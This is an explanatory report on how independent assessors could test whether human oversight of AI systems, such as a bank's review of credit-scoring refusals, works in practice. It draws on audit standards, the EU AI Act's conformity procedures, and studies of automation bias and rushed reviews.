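# Independent Assessment of Whether AI Governance Mechanisms Work in Practice

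## What it means to assess a governance mechanism in operation

Organisations that use AI to screen job applicants, score loans or sort insurance claims usually add human checks. A member of staff reviews the system's recommendations, a manager can switch it off, specialists handle difficult cases, and people who receive a bad decision can appeal. Governance mechanisms are arrangements like these, meant to keep the use of an AI system acceptable. An effectiveness assessment is an independent examination of whether such a mechanism worked in real use over a stated period. It ends with a reported conclusion that others can rely on.

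The main case is human oversight, in which people are assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, treats oversight as one safety layer within broader risk management, because oversight cannot address every risk. The framework also covers the risks that human intervention introduces. An overseer who overrules a correct output does harm, so a high number of overrides does not prove that oversight works. Stop procedures, escalation and appeals differ in who acts and when, but an assessor can ask whether each one worked when someone needed it.

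### The people and organisations involved

A bank might buy a credit-scoring system from a software company. Branch staff would enter applications and read the scores, and a loan officer would be responsible for reviewing every refusal the system recommends before the bank notifies the applicant.

The loan officer is an overseer, whose task is to monitor the system and intervene in it. The branch staff are users, who work with the system but have no duty to supervise it. The applicant is an affected person and may never see the system. All of them have a stake in human agency, meaning their real ability to understand, refuse, change, stop or contest what the system does. The strength of that ability can vary between groups. The officer may have an override that works while the applicant does not know that a machine scored the application, so evidence that the override works would not show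 whether the applicant can appeal effectively.

Responsibility is also split between the software company and the bank. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the software company the provider, because it develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system professionally. The provider can build an override button and explain it in the manual, but only the deployer decides how many cases the officer must clear in an hour, and the deployer usually holds the best records of what the officer did. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), an audit protocol for AI agents, points out that the Act puts monitoring duties on deployers. Assessors of a mechanism in operation therefore have to work largely at the deployer.

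### Claim, criteria, evidence, conclusion

Accountants use "assurance" to mean an independent party's conclusion on a claim, measured against stated criteria, for people who rely on it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is their international reference for assurance on matters other than past financial results.

Under that standard, an assurance engagement has at least three separate parties. The responsible party, in this example the bank, answers for the thing under examination. The practitioner is the assessor. The "intended users" are the people who will rely on the report, such as a regulator or a business partner. They need not use the AI system, so "relying parties" is a less confusing name. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says they typically receive the responsible party's services, assets or information, so for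 a bank they could include the applicants. The responsible party may be one of the relying parties, but not the only one. Consulting work, by contrast, generally benefits only the client.

In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the assessor tests a claim the bank has made, such as that trained officers reviewed every recommended refusal in 2026 and had the authority to reverse it. In a direct engagement, the assessor measures the mechanism instead of checking the bank's own measurement.

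To test a claim, an assessor needs criteria to measure it against. The IAASB requires these criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, applies this to AI. Brown argues that nobody can audit the claim that a system is fair, but that an auditor can check whether it selects people from different groups at rates within a defined tolerance. The claim that "a human is in control" is also too vague to audit.

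The result of an assessment can also depend on the criteria chosen. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Similarly, if one assessor of oversight counts how often officers open the file and another counts how many wrong refusals they catch, a diligent but poorly trained team could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

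The IAASB warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Watching someone carry out a control is generally better evidence than asking about it, and a record made at the time is generally better than a later recollection.

An assessor can give two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the assessor gives a positive opinion, for example that the mechanism operated effectively. With limited assurance, the assessor does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. Either way, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined. This matters a lot for AI because a provider might update the model the week after the assessor leaves, and the officers would then be reviewing a system that makes different mistakes.

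The usual objection to applying a model from accountancy to AI is that an AI system changes while a balance sheet does not. Brown accepts part of this and lists open questions, such as how many outputs make a sufficient sample. But he holds that the accounting profession already has workable answers on independence, evidence and reporting, and that the field should spend its effort on criteria. The objection seems weaker for governance mechanisms than for AI models, because a review step is a human procedure inside an organisation, and auditors have long experience of testing those. It still has some force, because whether a reviewer catches errors depends partly on which errors the model makes.

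### Design adequacy and operational effectiveness

Auditors of company accounts distinguish between failures in an internal control's design and failures in its operation. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the US regulator of public company auditors, covers both. To test a control's design, the auditor determines whether it would prevent or detect serious errors if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. To test its operation, the auditor determines whether it is running as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence. The corresponding terms for AI governance mechanisms are design adequacy and operational effectiveness.

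SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports clearly illustrate the distinction between design and operation. Companies that host data or run software for other businesses commission these reports from accounting firms to show customers that their controls are sound. According to the accounting firm Kahn Litwin, the auditor in a Type 1 report judges only how the controls were designed as of a single day, while in a Type 2 report the auditor also judges how effectively they operated over a period. According to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, that period is commonly 12 months but can range from six to 18, and many clients prefer a Type 2 because a Type 1 doesn't cover how the controls operated.

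A Type 2 report contains the parts of assurance in one document. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists them as a description of the system, a written assertion by management that the controls were well designed and worked throughout the period, and the auditor's opinion, with the tests and their results. For example, the report that ANS (2025), a managed services company, obtained on its security controls covers 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025 and presents management's assertion first, then the auditor's report and the description of the system.

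SOC 2 is a useful format to imitate here. Its criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but they do not specifically cover human oversight of AI. A Type 2 report is also only as trustworthy as its auditor. The AICPA, the American accountants' body that sets the rules for these reports, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services.

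The bank's policy says that a trained loan officer reviews each recommended refusal and may reverse it. An examiner who assessed only the design, on a single date, could well approve this policy. But if the system's logs show that officers confirm almost every refusal within a few seconds, in less time than it takes to open an applicant's file, then the review probably protects nobody, even though someone performs it every day.

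A careless test of operation could miss this too. Every case has a signature from an officer with the right training and the authority to say no, so if the bank's written procedure requires only a signature, the control is "operating as designed". Operational effectiveness in the sense that matters for AI oversight also requires the mechanism to catch wrong refusals.

The audit standards do contain tools for testing this. The PCAOB ranks tests by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone. In re-performance, the assessor would review a sample of the same loan files afresh and compare the results with the officers' decisions. This comparison is necessary because speed alone proves little. Some refusals are obvious, and the officers may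 have been right to approve them quickly.

Two other auditing rules apply well here. First, an individual control can be effective despite some deviations, so one missed case does not mean the mechanism has failed. Second, an auditor ordinarily needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works. A few dozen files might be enough to show that the bank's officers are approving cases without proper review, but showing that they reviewed cases properly all year would take more.

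Faithful operation cannot make up for bad design. If officers see only a score and none of the applicant's documents, they can follow the procedure faithfully for twelve months and still be unable to spot a mistake. The IAASB's rules for reports on outsourced services reflect this. If a company will not state that its controls are suitably designed, the auditor will probably be unable to give an opinion on whether they operated effectively.

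### First, second and third parties

In ordinary usage, a first-party assessment is an organisation's assessment of itself, even if a separate internal department does the work. A second-party assessment comes from a customer or business partner with an interest in the result, as when a large company inspects its supplier. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both sides. Effectiveness assessment is third-party because it is an independent examination.

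Not everyone uses the words this way. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, interviewed by the newsletter fathomai for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, calls audit firms and certification bodies the second party and the accreditors who supervise them the third party. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes a spectrum instead of numbered parties. Self-assessment is at the low end, verification by a reasonably disinterested outsider is in the middle, and investigators whom nobody can restrict in what they examine or how they describe it are at the high end. An assessor whom the bank hires under an agreed scope would sit in the middle.

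Self-assessment has advantages. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, notes that insiders have better access to relevant material and that internal evaluations were more mature than external ones. But the agency found that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. The word "audit" does not reliably show whether an assessment was internal or external. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI systems fit together with their surroundings, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

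### Four objects of assessment

A second confusion is about what is being assessed. Sullivan complains that "AI audit" can refer to entirely different activities, and that "a clean description of the target of evaluation is noticeably absent" from current practice. *AI assessments*, a policy paper by EY and two accountancy bodies, sorts existing assessments into governance, conformity and performance assessments. Here it helps to separate four objects of assessment.

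An assessor can examine the model's behaviour. For example, they could run a bank's scoring system on test loan applications and measure its error rates for different groups of people, without meeting a loan officer.

Another is the management system, which is the organisation's policies, roles and procedures for handling AI in general. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for these systems, and certification shows that the bank has a conforming one in place. Brown points out that an organisation can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results.

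Product conformity is a separate matter. It means that the scoring system, as the provider supplies it, meets the requirements of a law or standard. A conformity assessment is the formal procedure for showing this.

Effectiveness assessment covers the last object, a mechanism in use. In this example, that is the bank's review step as these officers applied it to this caseload between January and December. The assessment may draw on work about the other objects, since knowing where the model tends to go wrong tells an assessor which cases the officers should have caught. But a good result for one object does not carry over to another. A certified bank can use an accurate model and still have a review step that nobody takes seriously, and careful review by the officers does not show that the model is good.

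EY's categories have no obvious place for assessing a mechanism in use. Its governance assessments determine whether appropriate policies, processes and personnel are in place, which is mostly a question about design. Auditors do have the concept of assessing operation, however. The IAASB's examples of what an assurance engagement can examine include the operating effectiveness of procedures for hiring and training staff. NTIA likewise thinks an audit should check whether a system's processes and controls are "as claimed".

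### A service without a settled standard

As of December 2026, assessing the effectiveness of human oversight is an emerging service with no settled standard. The nearest European text is a draft, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, the draft contains requirements and guidance for human oversight, primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is therefore closer to the provider's side of the problem than to the bank's daily routine.

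The finished text could be published quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible for it, adopted an exceptional procedure under which a draft that does well in the public enquiry skips the formal vote. They would address comments from the enquiry in the next version, so the first edition may appear with known objections unresolved. A separate international document, ISO/IEC (2025) draft 42105, was open for comment until February 2026. It offers guidance on human oversight rather than requirements an assessor could test against.

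The most serious gap is in criteria. Brown gives the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled those audits on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, the audit firms handled the procedural questions well enough, but they found hardly any established criteria for how the algorithms behaved and had to construct their own from the text of the law. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, similarly told fathomai that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define what "good" means. This can produce an assessment that fits the client's situation closely, but assessors start from scratch in every engagement, and readers can't compare one firm's results with another's.

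## What formal conformity procedures check and what they leave out

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and provides a formal procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. That procedure is an obvious place to look for a check on whether oversight works. The bank's credit-scoring system is a useful example because the Act treats scoring individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The Act lists this use in Annex III, alongside other sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

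Banks and their suppliers do not have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement does not cover Article 43, which contains the conformity procedures and has applied since 2 August 2026, so the procedures are already in force before the requirements they are meant to check.

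Some systems may stay exempt for much longer, because a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to a type and model of system rather than to each copy, so a software company that sold its scoring system to one bank in 2026 could still sell unchanged copies to other banks in 2029. A provider that retrains its model could lose the exemption if the retraining counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

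### What the provider and the bank must do

Article 14 requires the software company, as the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, according to the annotated copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The company can build oversight measures into the system, such as an override button, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of large loans, or do both.

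Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do. The table applies them to the bank, with invented examples.

| What overseers must be able to do | What the software company could show before the sale | What depends on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A manual that lists known weaknesses, such as poor accuracy for self-employed applicants | Whether officers know the manual and have time to look for odd results |
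| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily | A warning on the screen and in the training material | Whether officers still question the score after months of seeing it be right |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what each score means | Whether officers draw the right conclusion about a particular applicant |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override that works | Whether officers who use it often get into trouble with their manager |
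| Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | A stop function that works in testing | Whether someone on duty may use it, and whether the bank can then process loans by hand |

Under Article 14, the provider only has to enable overseers to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

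Under Article 14(5), deployers of remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, so it could be absent in some of the settings where a false match does the most harm. This is among the Act's most specific oversight requirements, but two people who each glance at a match and click "confirm" would formally satisfy it.

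The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's duties separately. As a deployer, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If the bank has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

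Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Article 26 does not limit how many cases an officer may review in an hour, and the bank does not have to measure how many wrong refusals its officers catch. The July 2026 amendments also softened the Act's general duty on staff knowledge of AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support this knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stricter requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains in place.

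### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Two procedures apply to the uses in Annex III. Under Annex VI, called internal control, the provider assesses itself. Under Annex VII, a notified body (an outside organisation designated by an EU state) examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

The software company cannot choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers to use internal control for all systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include those for credit scoring, hiring, education and law enforcement. Only biometric systems, in point 1, can go to a notified body. Their providers may choose either procedure if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European standards whose use creates a presumption that a system complies with the law) or, where applicable, the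 Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. The market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system.

The amending regulation lists codes that define what each notified body may assess, and only three cover Annex III uses: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Notified bodies could still assess other Annex III systems in two ways. A system that also falls under the product laws in Section A of Annex I follows the product procedure, which may involve a notified body. The Commission can also extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to the other Annex III uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity, so evidence about failures of oversight could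 affect its decision.

For the credit-scoring system, the software company makes the three checks listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the credit-scoring system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation. This is a first-party assessment, so the bank learns only what the seller has concluded about its own product.

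A notified body can go much further. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it can require more evidence or further tests from the provider, and it must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can get access to the training data and, as a last resort, the trained model. Since human oversight is among the requirements, a demanding notified body could ask for a trial in which trained operators try to spot false matches. The trial would provide valuable evidence about the design, but the operators would not be the deployer's staff and would know they were being watched.

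### Where the gap lies

The gap follows from the Act's definition of conformity assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, gives the definition as demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on such systems. Section 2 includes Article 14, on designing systems that people can oversee, but the deployer's duties in Article 26 are in Section 3. The procedures also cover the provider's quality management system, which is in Section 3, but none of the deployer's duties. So the assessment checks whether the software company built a system that people can oversee, but it doesn't require anyone to visit a branch and check whether the bank's officers oversee it.

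The timing of the assessment has the same effect. The provider must complete it before the system goes on the market and has to repeat it only after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change to the AI system. If the bank halved its team of loan officers and doubled their caseload, oversight might collapse, but the conformity assessment would still stand because the system itself had not changed.

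A defender of the Act could reply that product law normally works this way. A lift's manufacturer shows that the lift is safe, and other rules govern how the building's owner maintains it. The Act does contain several checks after the sale, so it is fair to ask how much they could reveal about the officers' work.

### Checks after the system is in use

Providers must run a post-market monitoring system, which collects and reviews experience from the use of their products. This could reveal differences between banks that no single bank can see. For example, if officers at most of the software company's customers reverse one recommended refusal in 20, while officers at one bank reverse one in 2,000, someone should ask that bank why. But the provider depends heavily on what its customers send, and deployers have to inform it only "where relevant". Under a special rule, banks also fulfil the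 Act's monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

The amendments make providers less likely to collect such data in a uniform way. Lawmakers removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring plans and instead required it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers also have little commercial reason to tell customers that the customers' own staff are not paying attention.

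Logs are more direct evidence. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logs might show how long a score was on the screen before the officer confirmed it, but if officers enter their decisions in separate loan software, they might show only what the model did. An assessor who arrives in January to give an opinion on the previous year could find that the bank has already deleted the records from the spring. Banks may keep logs longer, since they must store them with their financial services documentation. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires the logs to identify the people who verified the results.

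Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank would therefore have to describe how it will implement human oversight and notify the authority of the assessment's results. A careful reader could spot a bad design from this description, and a later assessor could test the claims in it. But the bank writes it before any officer has reviewed a case, so it contains no evidence of how the reviews went.

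Incident reports come from real use. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a bank that found its officers had approved discriminatory refusals might well have to report it. But the bank has to notice the problem first, and it is less likely to do so if its review step has stopped working. A lack of incident reports is therefore poor evidence that oversight works.

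Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act, could find out the most. For a bank's loan decisions, this is normally the financial supervisor. Under the amending regulation, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, can enter business premises, examine records, ask staff for explanations, order access to an AI system and appoint independent external auditors. An inspector with these powers could ask loan officers how they reach their decisions and compare their answers with the records, which would come close to an effectiveness assessment.

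However, the AI Office will inspect few banks' lending operations. It supervises systems that a provider builds on its own or its corporate group's general-purpose AI model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can act against a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. National authorities can inspect the bank under general EU market surveillance law, and the bank would have to cooperate. But they enforce the law and have no duty to give the bank's customers or business partners a regular opinion on whether the review step worked over the past year. They may also never inspect a bank that nobody complains about.

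The last of the later checks is a notified body's surveillance of a provider's quality management system. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), four staff members of the German Accreditation Body writing in their own names, consider this surveillance essential. They argue that a one-time inspection of an AI system is inconclusive, because the system may change as it learns or behave unpredictably, and that only observation over time can show whether an organisation follows its own procedures. They conclude that Annex VII largely meets this need, since the surveillance can include the provider's post-market monitoring. Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment.

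Their criticism of Annex VI seems right, but their view of Annex VII is too generous as a check on how well people oversee the system. Annex VII gives the notified body a right to enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, but not the deployer's offices. It would learn about overseers only from what the provider has collected and any extra tests the notified body runs on the system.

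Oddly, under the amended rules, AI in a medical device will often get continuing scrutiny from a notified body, while software that scores loan applicants will get none. Jacobs and colleagues objected to the Commission's original proposal because it could have let some products pass without a test of the AI system. The final text keeps the technical checks and adds both the assessment and the surveillance of the quality management system.

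### Standards and methods for checking oversight

Harmonised standards could make Article 14 more precise. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has completed its public enquiry, but it can give a presumption of conformity only once it is final and the EU has published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Even then it will mostly help providers. The international guidance in ISO/IEC 42105 would not create a presumption by itself. A small change in the amending regulation is more promising for deployers, because it requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26 as well. Those guidelines could become the closest thing to official criteria for the bank's side of oversight.

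*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the Act's obligations for high-risk systems into 11 broad requirements and matches each one to verification methods from standards, audit manuals and research. It classifies every method as either a control, which is a safeguard in the organisation's processes, or a test, which is an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves.

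All seven methods listed for human agency and oversight are controls. An evaluator would confirm that an operator can take over the system manually, assess whether operators can supervise it, and check that the organisation has defined and documented its oversight arrangements. The evaluator would also look at informed consent, user preferences, the ability to opt in or out, and tamper-evident logs. By contrast, five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests, including stress testing and deliberate attacks on the system.

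Buscemi and colleagues present their mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and an evaluator could assess whether operators are "able to supervise" by giving them wrong outputs and counting how many they catch. But the list doesn't require this test. An evaluator could complete all seven checks at the bank and find a working override and excellent logs without learning whether any officer had ever caught a wrong refusal.

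### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A business partner may well see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the bank before any of the Act's oversight rules apply. Besides reviewing paperwork, certifiers look for evidence that the bank follows its own procedures, and they return for surveillance audits. They might ask to see records of the loan review.

The certificate still does not show that the review worked. The auditor judges the whole management system, and the loan review might be one of many procedures they sample from. A review procedure that requires only a signature could also pass the audit. Buscemi and colleagues describe the standard's requirements as process-oriented and note that it does not specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act. In their list of oversight methods, they cite the standard only for checking that arrangements are defined and documented.

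Conformity procedures are also limited by the assessor's competence. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a body accredited only to audit management systems lacks the competence to assess technical systems, although ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. A reader should also check the certificate's scope, which might cover the department that develops software but not the one that decides on loans.

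### Rules outside the EU

Other jurisdictions have even fewer formal checks, at least for general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer of their own. It covered four areas, including evaluation and verification. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, the study found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

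The survey covers general-purpose models, so it is only indirect evidence of how well governments check human oversight in a bank. However, it found that binding duties, where they exist, tend to fall on the organisations that buy and use AI, and that regulators with older mandates usually enforce them. In many of these places, a bank that used a general-purpose model to assess loans would probably answer to its existing supervisor for its officers' review.

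## How human oversight fails in real use

Formal conformity procedures don't show whether a bank's loan officers catch wrong refusals. However, researchers and journalists have studied people in similar positions, including radiologists, recruiters, job-centre clerks and insurance doctors, and their findings give an assessor a good idea of what to look for.

Some of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments and some from the field. In an experiment, the researchers usually know which outputs are wrong, so they can count how many the participants catch and show whether people are prone to a failure. But the participants know they are in a study, and they have no backlog of cases or manager to worry about. Field data can show how people behave in a particular workplace under real pressure, but usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong. If clerks override a system in 1% of cases, they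 may be neglecting their work, or the system may be right 99% of the time.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, explains that proving a machine unduly influenced an overseer requires knowing what the overseer should have decided. In hiring, the provider and the employer may define fairness differently, so there may be no agreed correct decision. The analysis concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only viable way to prove that an oversight scheme is prone to automation bias. That seems too pessimistic for errors that can be checked, such as a loan refusal based on a misread income figure.

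### Errors that overseers miss

One reason overseers miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily. In a well-known experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

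*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The table shows how readers in both experiments responded to wrong AI output.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | The same scans with a false AI alarm |
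|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping. The brain scan figures compare the same scans with and without AI, which comes closer to isolating the harm. The experiments also gave different results on whether long experience protects people. Each brain scan percentage is based on only 30 readings, so an assessor at the bank should not assume that senior loan officers are immune.

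*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The error rate was also artificial, with wrong suggestions making up 30% of the main set, and errors might be much rarer in a live system. Rarer errors could make oversight worse, since people who have seen a system be right for months have less reason to keep checking it.

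Training does not reliably solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

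The average probably understates the effect, because three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the physicians who received that set did as well as the others on those three cases, they scored only about 62% on the three flawed ones. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

People can change their minds after seeing an AI output for reasons other than deference. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for revising their readings. Some said the AI's output helped them notice something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When residents changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason. An assessor who sees only the final decisions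 could not tell whether someone had looked again or simply deferred to the AI.

Even in an experiment, the number of automation bias cases depends on how the term is defined. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, recorded automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Such matches are easy to count, but they would include residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

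Researchers are still testing remedies. In January 2026, Lahore University of Management Sciences started a trial with a planned 50 participants. It tests whether physicians are less likely to accept a model's wrong recommendations when they are shown its usual accuracy and colour-coded confidence signals for each case.

### Bias that overseers leave in place

Overseers can also know about a problem and still fail to correct it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task or decided how much of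 a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

One group decided without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The last group saw grades from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

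Even so, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet these professionals often went against the model. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it would help. Most participants would have earned more by always following the model. If the bank's officers disagreed with the scoring system in almost half of all cases, they would look independent to an assessor, but the system could still be pushing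 their decisions in a discriminatory direction.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest some reasons. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of an experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for overseers who get little more than a warning. It did not test overseers with clear rules for overriding the AI, and the stakes were a few euros rather than someone's career or home.

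### Too little time or authority

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks had the final say. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas, early statistics showed that clerks overrode the system in just under 1% of cases, and later figures were still below 4%. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They had to give a justification only when they disagreed with the system.

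The low override rate is strong evidence of a problem here because it comes with an explanation of why clerks did not object. But it misses the cases where clerks adjusted the answers they entered to influence the result, which they sometimes did. The software would have recorded these cases as agreement, even though a person had in effect made the decision. AlgorithmWatch also reports that practice varied between offices: in many places the computer was the ultimate decision-maker, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. An assessor who visited only one job centre could easily have got the wrong impression of the whole country.

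The most extreme figures on review time come from the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained internal documents about a system that let the company's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

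Nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the documents show that there was no individual medical review, whether or not the denials were correct. Cigna denies using the system to cut costs at patients' expense, according to OPB, a public broadcaster. Two members of its health plans sued, arguing that state rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, according to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine.

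Patients can appeal against a denial, and appeals sometimes work well for those who use them. A later ProPublica article reports figures cited by a congressional committee chair for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people). Members appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. That rate can't be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figures also cover different decisions from the instant rejections.

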